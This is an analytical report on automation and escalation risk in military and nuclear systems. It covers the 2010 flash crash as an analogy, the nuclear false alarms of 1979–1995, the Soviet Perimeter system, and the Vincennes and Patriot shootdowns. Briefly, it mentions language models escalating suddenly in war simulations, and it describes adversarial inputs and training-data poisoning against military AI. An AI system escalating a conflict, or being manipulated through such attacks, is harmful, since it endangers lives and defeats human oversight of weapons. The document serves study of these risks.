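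A constant ratio is a simplification. Real weapons run out of ammunition, real software has thresholds and upper limits, and escalation has been sudden in some simulations where language models play opposing leaders. The example shows why speed and steepness are separate problems, but not how steeply any real system would respond.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

People who worry that machines could escalate a conflict before humans can intervene call this a "flash war", after a "flash crash" on the American stock market. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash in September 2010.

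Share prices had already fallen by more than 4% that day because of worries about European debt. At 2.32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although few of the new trades came from anybody who wanted to keep the contracts.

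Share indices fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. Then, at 2.45 pm and 28 seconds, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The pause didn't cover individual shares, some of which changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000 before order returned at about 3 pm. The exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices.

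The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* treats high-frequency algorithms as the main cause of the flash crash. The regulators gave a more mixed account, in which one large, clumsy sale in an unsettled market started the slide and high-frequency traders made it worse. The regulators' account is arguably more worrying for the military comparison, because the crash it describes needed no malfunction, only a simple rule that a person had chosen and other programs that responded to it sensibly.

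The five-second pause gave buyers a chance to return. People had done the useful thinking beforehand, when they wrote the rule, and not during the pause itself. Humans can therefore keep some control over very fast machines by deciding in advance when the machines must stop.

The exchange could halt trading for everyone at once, but no one can halt all sides in a war. Altmann and Sauer made this objection in 2017, and the paper on flash war accepts it. The paper proposes a treaty that would build circuit breakers into all military AI. These would rely on a measure of escalation based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. If it rose too quickly, both sides' systems would scale back or pause their attacks but continue surveillance.

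Two enemies seem unlikely to agree on that measure, let alone trust each other's software to obey it. The writers also concede that an aggressor might reach its objectives without tripping the breaker. A navy could seize an islet in ten minutes and then benefit from a compulsory pause. They reply that a small defeat is better than a large war, but many governments would dispute that if they were the ones losing territory.

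A navy could instead install a circuit breaker on its own ships, such as a rule that the software may fire at most four missiles before an officer has to approve more. This would interrupt the loop without a treaty if the other side's machines are only reacting. But it would leave the ship exposed to a real attack, which is the risk that made the navy want to delegate.

The analogy also exaggerates how fast a war could grow. Trades can be executed electronically, but missiles and ships take time to move after an order is given. A missile flying at a kilometre a second needs 100 seconds to cover 100 km, and a warship at 30 knots needs almost two hours. An American destroyer has fewer than a hundred missile tubes and can't reload them in a firefight. In 13 seconds, two fleets could fire at whatever was already in range, but they couldn't bring up reinforcements.

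Cyber and electronic attacks are the main exception, because they arrive about as quickly as the order to launch them. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, list both automated responses to cyber attacks and encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles as routes to unintended escalation.

A flash skirmish therefore seems more plausible than a flash war, but it could still be very dangerous. Unlike the trades, which the exchanges could cancel, the sinking of a frigate could not be undone. The two governments would have to decide what to do next with hundreds of sailors dead and no clear idea of who fired first.

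### When conditions differ from the tests

So far the machines have done what their makers intended, but a crisis is likely to produce untested conditions in which brittle software can fail. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) explain in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that older, rule-based software is also brittle because it can follow only the rules people have given it. Engineers would have to train a warning system on simulated surprise nuclear attacks because there are no real ones to learn from.

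Such a system might also work perfectly for years, leading people to trust it more than they should. Years without a false alarm in peacetime are weak evidence of how it would perform with two fleets at sea, half the radars jammed and missile units leaving their bases.

An enemy can also manipulate what the software sees and learns. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues described two kinds of attack on systems that learn from data. An enemy can craft an input that makes a neural network, the kind of model behind most modern image recognition, give a false result with high confidence. It can also poison the training data so that the system learns the wrong patterns. An accuracy of 99% in tests is reassuring if targets turn up at random, but an enemy will look for the inputs that cause the other 1% of results and use only those.

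A third party that wanted a war between two countries could hack one country's weapon and use it against the other. Horowitz and colleagues call this catalytic escalation. They thought it unlikely, but considered it the worst case for hacked nuclear drones.

People also make mistakes and fall for tricks, but rarely all at once. In 2007 eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line together, and one software fault disabled the navigation, fuel systems and some of the communications on all eight. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, centres his argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) on this kind of simultaneous failure. A faulty autonomous weapon may go on attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition or somebody regains control, and every other weapon with the same software may be doing the same.

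Suppose a navy has 100 armed drones, and each has a 1% chance of mistaking a particular fishing boat from a rival country for a warship and firing on it. On average, one drone will make this mistake. If the drones err independently, there is usually a mistake or two and virtually no chance that all 100 will fire. If they run identical software on similar pictures, there is a 99% chance that none will fire and a 1% chance that they all will. A safety report that gave only the average would be the same for both fleets. Yet the rival's government might forgive an attack by one drone as an accident, while an attack by all 100 would look as if it had been ordered.

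Using several different programs would reduce this danger, though it costs more and makes maintenance harder. Shared software also has an advantage over human officers, because engineers can correct a fault in every copy, whereas a navy has to retrain its officers one by one.

Testing helps, but Horowitz and colleagues concluded that error-free software isn't realistic outside very narrow uses. NASA employed teams of engineers to drive the errors in the space shuttle's software down to zero, and the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines of code, compared with more than 20 million for the F-35 fighter.

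### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

A system might still fail even if engineers could perfect each component. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that the parts can affect each other in ways the operators neither expect nor see. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack in which to intervene.

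Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators assumed it was shut. Believing that the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency supply. The problems with the valve and the light were both small, and only in combination did they lead to the meltdown.

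Perrow also thought such systems make contradictory demands on their managers. Their complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, but their tight coupling leaves no time for that and requires strict central procedures. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He concluded that the world should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

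A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, was more hopeful. They studied organisations that ought to have had frequent disasters but didn't, such as air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, crews with an average age of about 20 land jets on a moving deck, at night, among fuel and bombs. The researchers attributed the good record to leaders who gave priority to safety, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and authority for those closest to the danger. Even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing. The group's explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

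The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. He regarded this as a hard test for Perrow's theory, because no American nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident and the military had made enormous efforts to prevent it. He found many more dangerous incidents in the archives than he had expected.

As a safety measure, the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the base went silent, the crew could report whether it still existed. In January 1968 the bomber, which was carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the radar, officers in the United States would have lost contact with both the base and the aircraft, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

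Two checks used together catch fewer errors if they can fail for the same reason. Two independent checks that each miss one error in 100 will together miss only one in 10,000. But if a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as the same faulty sensor, the two together will miss about one in 900.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. He added that organisations learn too little from near misses because those involved want to avoid blame. He also described an "always/never" dilemma, in which nuclear forces must always be ready to fire on command and must never fire without a command. Horowitz and colleagues note that he thought meeting both demands was effectively impossible.

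Sagan's verdict is open to challenge, because a near miss can support either theory. A caught error shows both that the system produces errors and that it catches them. La Porte objected that his group had set out to describe how some organisations manage to be so reliable, and had never promised that others could copy them. No accidental nuclear explosion or war has occurred, and Sagan couldn't say how much of that was luck.

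For machines on opposite sides of a crisis, Perrow's theory seems the better guide. Automation tends to remove slack and so tighten coupling. A carrier crew can practise landings every day under a single command, whereas the fleets in the strait form one tightly coupled system that nobody commands as a whole, and half of its operators are trying to make the other half fail. Even a single command does not guarantee safety, since crews of the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft.

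### How machines could calm a crisis

Speed can also give people more time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need eight minutes to confirm the warning, and sending an order takes five, which leaves the leader 17 minutes to decide. If software cuts the confirmation to two minutes, the leader has 23. Horowitz suggests that extra time could ease the pressure to act on a false warning. It can do so only if the military gives the extra minutes to the leader and keeps its other checks. Horowitz and his co-authors warned in 2019 that a shorter launch procedure contains fewer steps at which somebody can catch a mistake.

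Fast defences could help for a similar reason. Some ships carry guns that automatically shoot at incoming missiles, because no human could react in time. A captain who trusts these guns to stop the first missile has less need to shoot first. A navy can therefore delegate missile interception to machines and still require an officer's approval before attacking a ship, which avoids the all-or-nothing choice in the table.

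Losing a machine may also create less demand for revenge than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the likely 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This is only one case, however, and Altmann and Sauer think that governments will use force more readily when they aren't risking their own soldiers. More frequent losses could then outweigh the lower risk from each one. If each lost aircraft with a crew carried a 10% risk of war and each lost drone 3%, two lost crews would create a total risk of 19%, but ten lost drones would create one of 26%.

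Machines might also be better than people at holding fire. They feel no fear or anger, and a crewless boat has no lives on board to protect, so it could take the first hit and wait to see whether it was a mistake. Its owners could also program it never to respond with more than 0.8 times the force of the last attack. A tired officer might exceed that limit during a crisis, but the boat would keep to it.

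The rule depends on measuring attacks accurately. A boat that overestimated the last attack by half would respond with 1.2 times the attack's actual force, even though it had calculated a restrained response. An enemy who learned the rule could also exploit it by making each attack just small enough to win the exchange.

The navy would also have trouble proving that the rule exists. Horowitz and colleagues compare a government that threatens automatic retaliation to a driver in a game of chicken who has torn out the steering wheel but can't show the other driver. A promise of automatic restraint has the same weakness, so the rival may keep preparing for an attack that the software would never launch.

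## History: false nuclear alarms and automated retaliation

Nuclear early warning provides the longest record of people having only minutes to decide whether to trust a machine's warning. Since about 1960, radars and later satellites have sent reports of possible missile launches to computers, which pass them to officers on duty. Some of those reports were badly wrong, and declassified papers show how the officers reacted, although most of the detailed papers are American.

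### How the American system sorted its alarms

The United States watched for an attack with satellites, which detected the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars, which tracked the missile some minutes later. A land-based missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could take far less.

Most of the data went through NORAD, the American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" to discuss anything odd. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. A "missile attack conference" would have included the president.

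In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. Officers held another 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, roughly one every four days. They also held four threat assessment conferences but no missile attack conference. Some false detections were unavoidable, because other heat sources resemble a rocket engine and a less sensitive satellite might miss a real launch.

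Some of these alarms came from real objects. In October 1979 a falling piece of rocket was misidentified on radar as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, and the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. He called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired missiles in a training exercise, and one possible flight path reached Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The resulting conference call ended after five minutes, once it was clear the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

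### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a simulation for testing NORAD's computers had somehow entered the live system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says the usual story, that a technician loaded the wrong training tape, is a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

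The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo that Odom (1979) forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell from the screen that the attack was false. But SAC and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within 60 seconds their officers noticed that it didn't match the screen. The screen showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but radars that were working normally detected none and satellites showed no launches.

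The threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president, but no nuclear-armed aircraft did.

Brown told Carter that the system had worked as designed and that the events were reassuring overall. But the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that there should be no errors in such matters.

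### The failed chip of June 1980

At 2.26 am on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and seconds later it showed 200. SAC phoned NORAD, whose screens were clear. Even so, within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, because bombers on the ground would be easy targets if the attack was real.

*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter, describes 2,020 missiles on Strategic Air Command's display after six minutes and 200 on the Pentagon's after 12 minutes. The Pentagon's display soon showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

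Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had decided within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a plausible attack, and they differed between command posts. It still took 32 minutes to close the threat assessment conference. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure for such a conference included preparing it.

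The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's officers had no screen that showed what their computers were transmitting, so they couldn't see the error. The same fault had caused a six-second alarm on 28 May. It recurred on 6 June, when NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. As in Perrow's normal accidents, a small fault became serious only because of how the other parts of the system worked.

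NORAD changed the format of the test messages and added the missing screen. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Brown told Carter that his confidence in the computers had weakened further. He also worried that officers who had seen many false alarms might ignore a real one.

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to starting a nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, was more critical and said the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". The senators are probably right, since nobody came near to deciding to launch. But the Soviet Union could also react to American precautions. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own. A defence official could only say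 he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

In the best-known story from these years, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski intended to phone Carter, Odom called again to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, date it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the hour of that alarm and the 2s on its displays fit the story better. If June is correct, the duty officers already doubted the numbers when Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president.

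### How much an alarm should change a mind

Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one period out of 10,000. If a period is an hour, that is a little less than one false alarm a year. The table shows the results over 100 million periods, first when the chance of attack in each period is one in a million, and then when it is one in 1,000, as it might be in a severe crisis. The numbers are illustrative.

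| | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | 100 | 100,000 |
| **Real alarms** | 99 | 99,000 |
| **False alarms** | about 10,000 | about 9,990 |
| **Chance that an alarm is real** | about 1% | about 91% |

The sensor is equally good in both columns, but an officer who hears the alarm can be almost sure it is false in calm times and should think it is probably real in the crisis. A government with the 67% threshold from the first-strike game would therefore attack only in the crisis.

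People have less reason to dismiss a false alarm during a crisis, even if false alarms are no more frequent then. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that officers doubted the November 1979 alarm from the start, partly because tensions were low.

The starting estimate can also be wrong. If leaders believe that the chance of attack is one in 1,000 when it is really one in a million, they will think an alarm has a 91% chance of being real when the true chance is about 1%. The sensor may also produce more false alarms in a crisis, when more aircraft are in the air and more missile units are on the move. If false alarms became ten times as common, then even if the chance of attack really were one in 1,000, an alarm would have only about a 50% chance of being real. Officers relying on the peacetime false alarm rate would still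 think it was 91%.

A second, independent sensor makes false alarms much easier to recognize. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the satellite. If the satellite gives an alarm during the crisis and the radar detects nothing when the missiles should be in view, the chance of a real attack falls from 91% to about 9%. But the radar result comes later, and a leader who fears losing his missiles may not want to wait.

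American warning systems also produced false alarms during the Cuban missile crisis, when the danger was as high as it has ever been, but no war followed. Officers in a crisis may demand more evidence before acting because they know how much harm a mistake would do.

### Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites. The Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*), and relations with the United States were very bad.

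A siren sounded and a red screen displayed a launch warning. The computers eventually reported five American missiles, with the highest confidence. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Petrov later said he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. By most accounts he decided in about five minutes, and he reported a malfunction to his superiors. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

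Petrov had a better reason than instinct to doubt the alarm. The Global Issues article *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) quotes him saying that people don't start a war "with only five missiles". If a report of just five missiles is ten times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, the chance that the alarm is real in the crisis column above falls from 91% to about 50%, which happens to match Petrov's own estimate. He had also seen no confirmation from radar.

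Petrov didn't know that the alarm was false. Facing a 50% chance of a nuclear attack, he chose to risk failing to report a real attack rather than risk reporting a false one.

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Some specialists on Soviet forces doubt this, because he couldn't launch anything and his superiors would probably have waited for radar confirmation before advising the leadership to retaliate. The story also rests largely on interviews he gave later. He probably did spare nervous leaders a frightening message during a tense month, but it is much less clear that they would have acted on it.

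On 25 January 1995, Russian radars picked up a large research rocket launched from the Norwegian coast. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. Global Issues describes the rocket as resembling the first phase of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system in response to the launch. By most accounts, officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

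Petrov's argument would have been less useful here, because Russian planners worried that the United States might begin a war with a single missile that blinded their radars. One rocket could therefore look like the start of a larger attack. But relations with Washington were much better than in 1983, which gave Yeltsin a good reason to wait. The evidence for how close he came to a decision is thin, and most of it comes from his own public statement.

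### RYaN and the war scare of 1983

Petrov's alarm came while the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was searching for signs of a coming attack. It called the search RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. In a 1981 speech, Yuri Andropov, then the KGB's chief, said its "main objective" was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) published the speech from Ukrainian KGB files.

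Officers abroad reported on signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries. In Moscow, a computer model combined many military, economic and political indicators. By American accounts, it scored the Soviet Union's overall power on a scale with the United States fixed at 100. The KGB's experts thought 60 was safe and 40 dangerous, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

Such a score measures weakness, not whether anyone is planning an attack. A bad year for the Soviet economy could lower it even if the Americans did nothing. The officers who sent reports from abroad knew what headquarters wanted, and Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that his colleagues sent alarming details they didn't believe. Even honest reports could mislead, because if each of 50 officers has a 5% chance of seeing something odd but innocent in a given week, there is a 92% chance that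 at least one of them will.

RYaN could therefore have made the next alarm more dangerous by persuading leaders that an attack was more likely. Historians disagree about whether it did, and much of the argument concerns Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. But the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board said in a secret 1990 review that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger", as The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports.

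Soviet documents show that senior intelligence officers, commanders and politicians feared a Western first strike to varying degrees. On 9 November, American photographs showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany, according to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Sceptics reply that fighters on air defence alert are not an attack force, and that the KGB was still building up RYaN in 1983.

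There is fairly good evidence that Soviet leaders were afraid, but the case that RYaN caused their fear is weaker. The programme began because Andropov already feared a surprise attack. Its computer may have reinforced that fear, but nobody has shown that the computer's score moved the Soviet leadership towards a strike.

### Perimeter

A false alarm is most dangerous when a government plans to launch on warning. The United States added this option to its war plan in the late 1970s. In a 1979 memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom objected that warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" anyway. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of these plans, thought the option weakened the old safeguard of confirming an attack before responding.

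Soviet leaders also feared that an American strike on Moscow could kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. In the 1980s their engineers responded with Perimeter, often called the "dead hand".

Accounts differ, and most rely on interviews with former Soviet officers. As Horowitz and colleagues describe it, leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. A network of sensors would then look for the light, radiation, tremors and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found them, the system would check its communications with the General Staff, the high command in Moscow. It would wait a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, for an order to stop. If none came, the decision would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the missiles in their silos.

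Perimeter was only semi-automatic, because people had to activate it and other people had to launch the command rockets. But the officers in the bunker would have known little except that bombs had exploded and they had lost contact with Moscow, and their whole job was to launch in that situation.

Defenders of Perimeter argue that it made nuclear war by mistake less likely. If a Soviet leader launched as soon as he heard an alarm during the crisis in the table, there would be a 9% chance that he was starting a nuclear war over a false alarm. Without Perimeter, waiting might leave him unable to retaliate, but with it he could wait, because nothing would happen if the alarm was false, and the bunker could respond after his death if it was real.

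This argument is serious and doesn't require the enemy to know about the system. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it was useless as a public threat, but it could still give leaders in Moscow a reason to wait before launching. They would have to trust the system, however, and there is no publicly known case of a leader delaying a launch because he trusted it.

Perimeter also created another way to launch by mistake. An accident would have to cause both a nuclear explosion and a loss of contact with Moscow while the system was active. That seems very unlikely, but the two conditions aren't independent, because a single bomb exploding by accident near Moscow could meet both. Similarly, the B-52 that crashed near Thule could have destroyed an American radar and looked like an attack. Blair was uneasy that Perimeter left launch orders to so few people and so much automation. Without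 Russian records, outsiders can't establish how well it would have worked or exactly how it changed later.

### How much the survived alarms prove

None of these alarms led to a nuclear launch. However, the historical record can't show how often false alarms lead to war, because a full nuclear war might have left no records and no historians to study them.

The absence of war after four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is also weak evidence that the risk was low. If each had carried a 20% risk of war, the United States would still have had a 41% chance of avoiding war in all four. The real risk was surely far lower, but the main evidence for this is how quickly the officers found the errors.

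The archives may also exaggerate the danger, because people remember the frightening cases better than the thousands of conferences that ended routinely. But Soviet and Chinese records are much less open, and the American memos come from officials who had reasons to defend their own system. Sagan complained that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes rather than the organisations that relied on them. He also noted that the alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political quarrel.

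According to the documents, independent sensors deserve at least as much credit as human judgement in these incidents, although people usually describe them as victories of human judgement over machines. Good judgement is much less useful to an officer who has nothing to check the screen against. In both 1979 and 1980, American officers could compare a false display with satellites and radars that showed nothing. Petrov had only one kind of sensor, so he had to guess.

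### AI in nuclear command and control in 2026

Computers have long helped to detect launches, retarget missiles and transmit orders, mostly by following rules that people wrote. Governments have said less about where they now use machine learning. When SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, published a major study in 2020, its lead author, Vincent Boulanin, said that nuclear-armed states had not been transparent about AI in their nuclear forces (SIPRI, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*).

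In September 2026, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to integrate AI into their nuclear command systems. They aim to process more information faster, which the Pentagon calls "decision advantage". Kimball campaigns for arms control, and his editorial describes a trend without naming specific programmes, so it is weak evidence of how far any of the three militaries has gone.

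AI could also steer the weapons themselves. Chernavskikh and Palayer, writing for SIPRI in 2025, give the example of Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Such a drone might be hard to recall, though it wouldn't itself decide to start a nuclear war. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

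Past false alarms give some idea of how AI might perform in a warning centre. Software could easily have caught the June 1980 error, because the command posts were displaying different numbers. The November 1979 alarm would have been harder to catch, because it came from a simulated attack, and a warning model would have to learn from simulated attacks. A model given only the false display might have rated an attack as more likely than the officers did.

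A model with access to all the sensors could have detected that the satellite and radar data did not match the display. Its designers would still have to decide what to show the officers. A single figure, such as a 91% chance of attack, would be quick to read, but it could hide the kind of mismatch that exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

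## History: accidents with military machines, and how rarely they have led to war

Officers dismissed the false nuclear alarms before anyone fired. Air-defence crews have faced similar decisions with conventional missiles, and some fired. In two well-documented cases, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

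### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links a powerful radar to computers and weapons. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of West Point cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner but the crew rejected the identification. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air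 Flight* (1988), supports only part of their account of the incident.

The ship's data tapes show that Aegis tracked the airliner accurately. The plane was climbing the whole time, and its transponder sent only a type of code that civilian aircraft use. But Aegis did not label it an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Identifying the plane was the crew's job, and an operator soon entered it as "unknown-assumed enemy". The civilian code didn't rule out an attack, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used such codes too.

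The crew labelled the airliner an F-14 because they misread an instrument. One operator used a separate device to read the aircraft's transponder, but for almost 90 seconds he left it aimed at the area around the airport while the airliner flew on. The device briefly displayed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried it to the ship. The code never reappeared, but by then several of the crew were convinced that the aircraft was an F-14.

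In the half-minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, an error they called "scenario fulfillment". The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but didn't check it. He later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

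The captain, Will Rogers, made his decision about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats, with a jammed gun and the ship turning so hard that books and equipment fell off the desks. The large screens he relied on could not show altitude. He also had reason to fear waiting too long, because a year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors.

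So the crew had no machine identification to reject. They trusted an electronic reading too easily, then failed to check accurate data. Kahn and colleagues are right that better use of the machine might have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the decision, but General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

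These officers were judging their own side, and in 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired. The tapes are better evidence than anyone's testimony. Several crew members remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet when the missiles hit, but it was at 13,500 feet and fell past 7,800 feet about half a minute later.

The crew's mistakes also shaped the American government's first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially said that the aircraft had been diving, had been outside its normal air corridor, and had been flying at more than 500 miles an hour. All three claims were wrong. A government given such an account by a rival after an accident may well conclude that the rival is lying.

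### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it needs an operator's approval to fire, while in automatic mode it fires on its own unless the operator intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to intercept ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for human approval.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It appeared to the battery's crew to be coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and the missile they fired killed both airmen.

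The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists several causes. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq might have, so it was broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed, probably without warning the crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. The battery was also operating "autonomously", meaning it had no direct link to headquarters while its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

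The British investigators found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators put more weight on the transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. Both explanations can be true, since a working transponder would have prevented the mistake and a more sceptical crew might have caught it.

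After this, commanders wanted a second look at any target before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that it couldn't shoot. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), the battalion's officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at the target without further orders. The system fired, and a missile destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

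The safeguard failed because an officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot what it implied. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Gulf War had left the Army very confident in the automatic mode, and in 1992 Hawley had advised against relying on it, without success.

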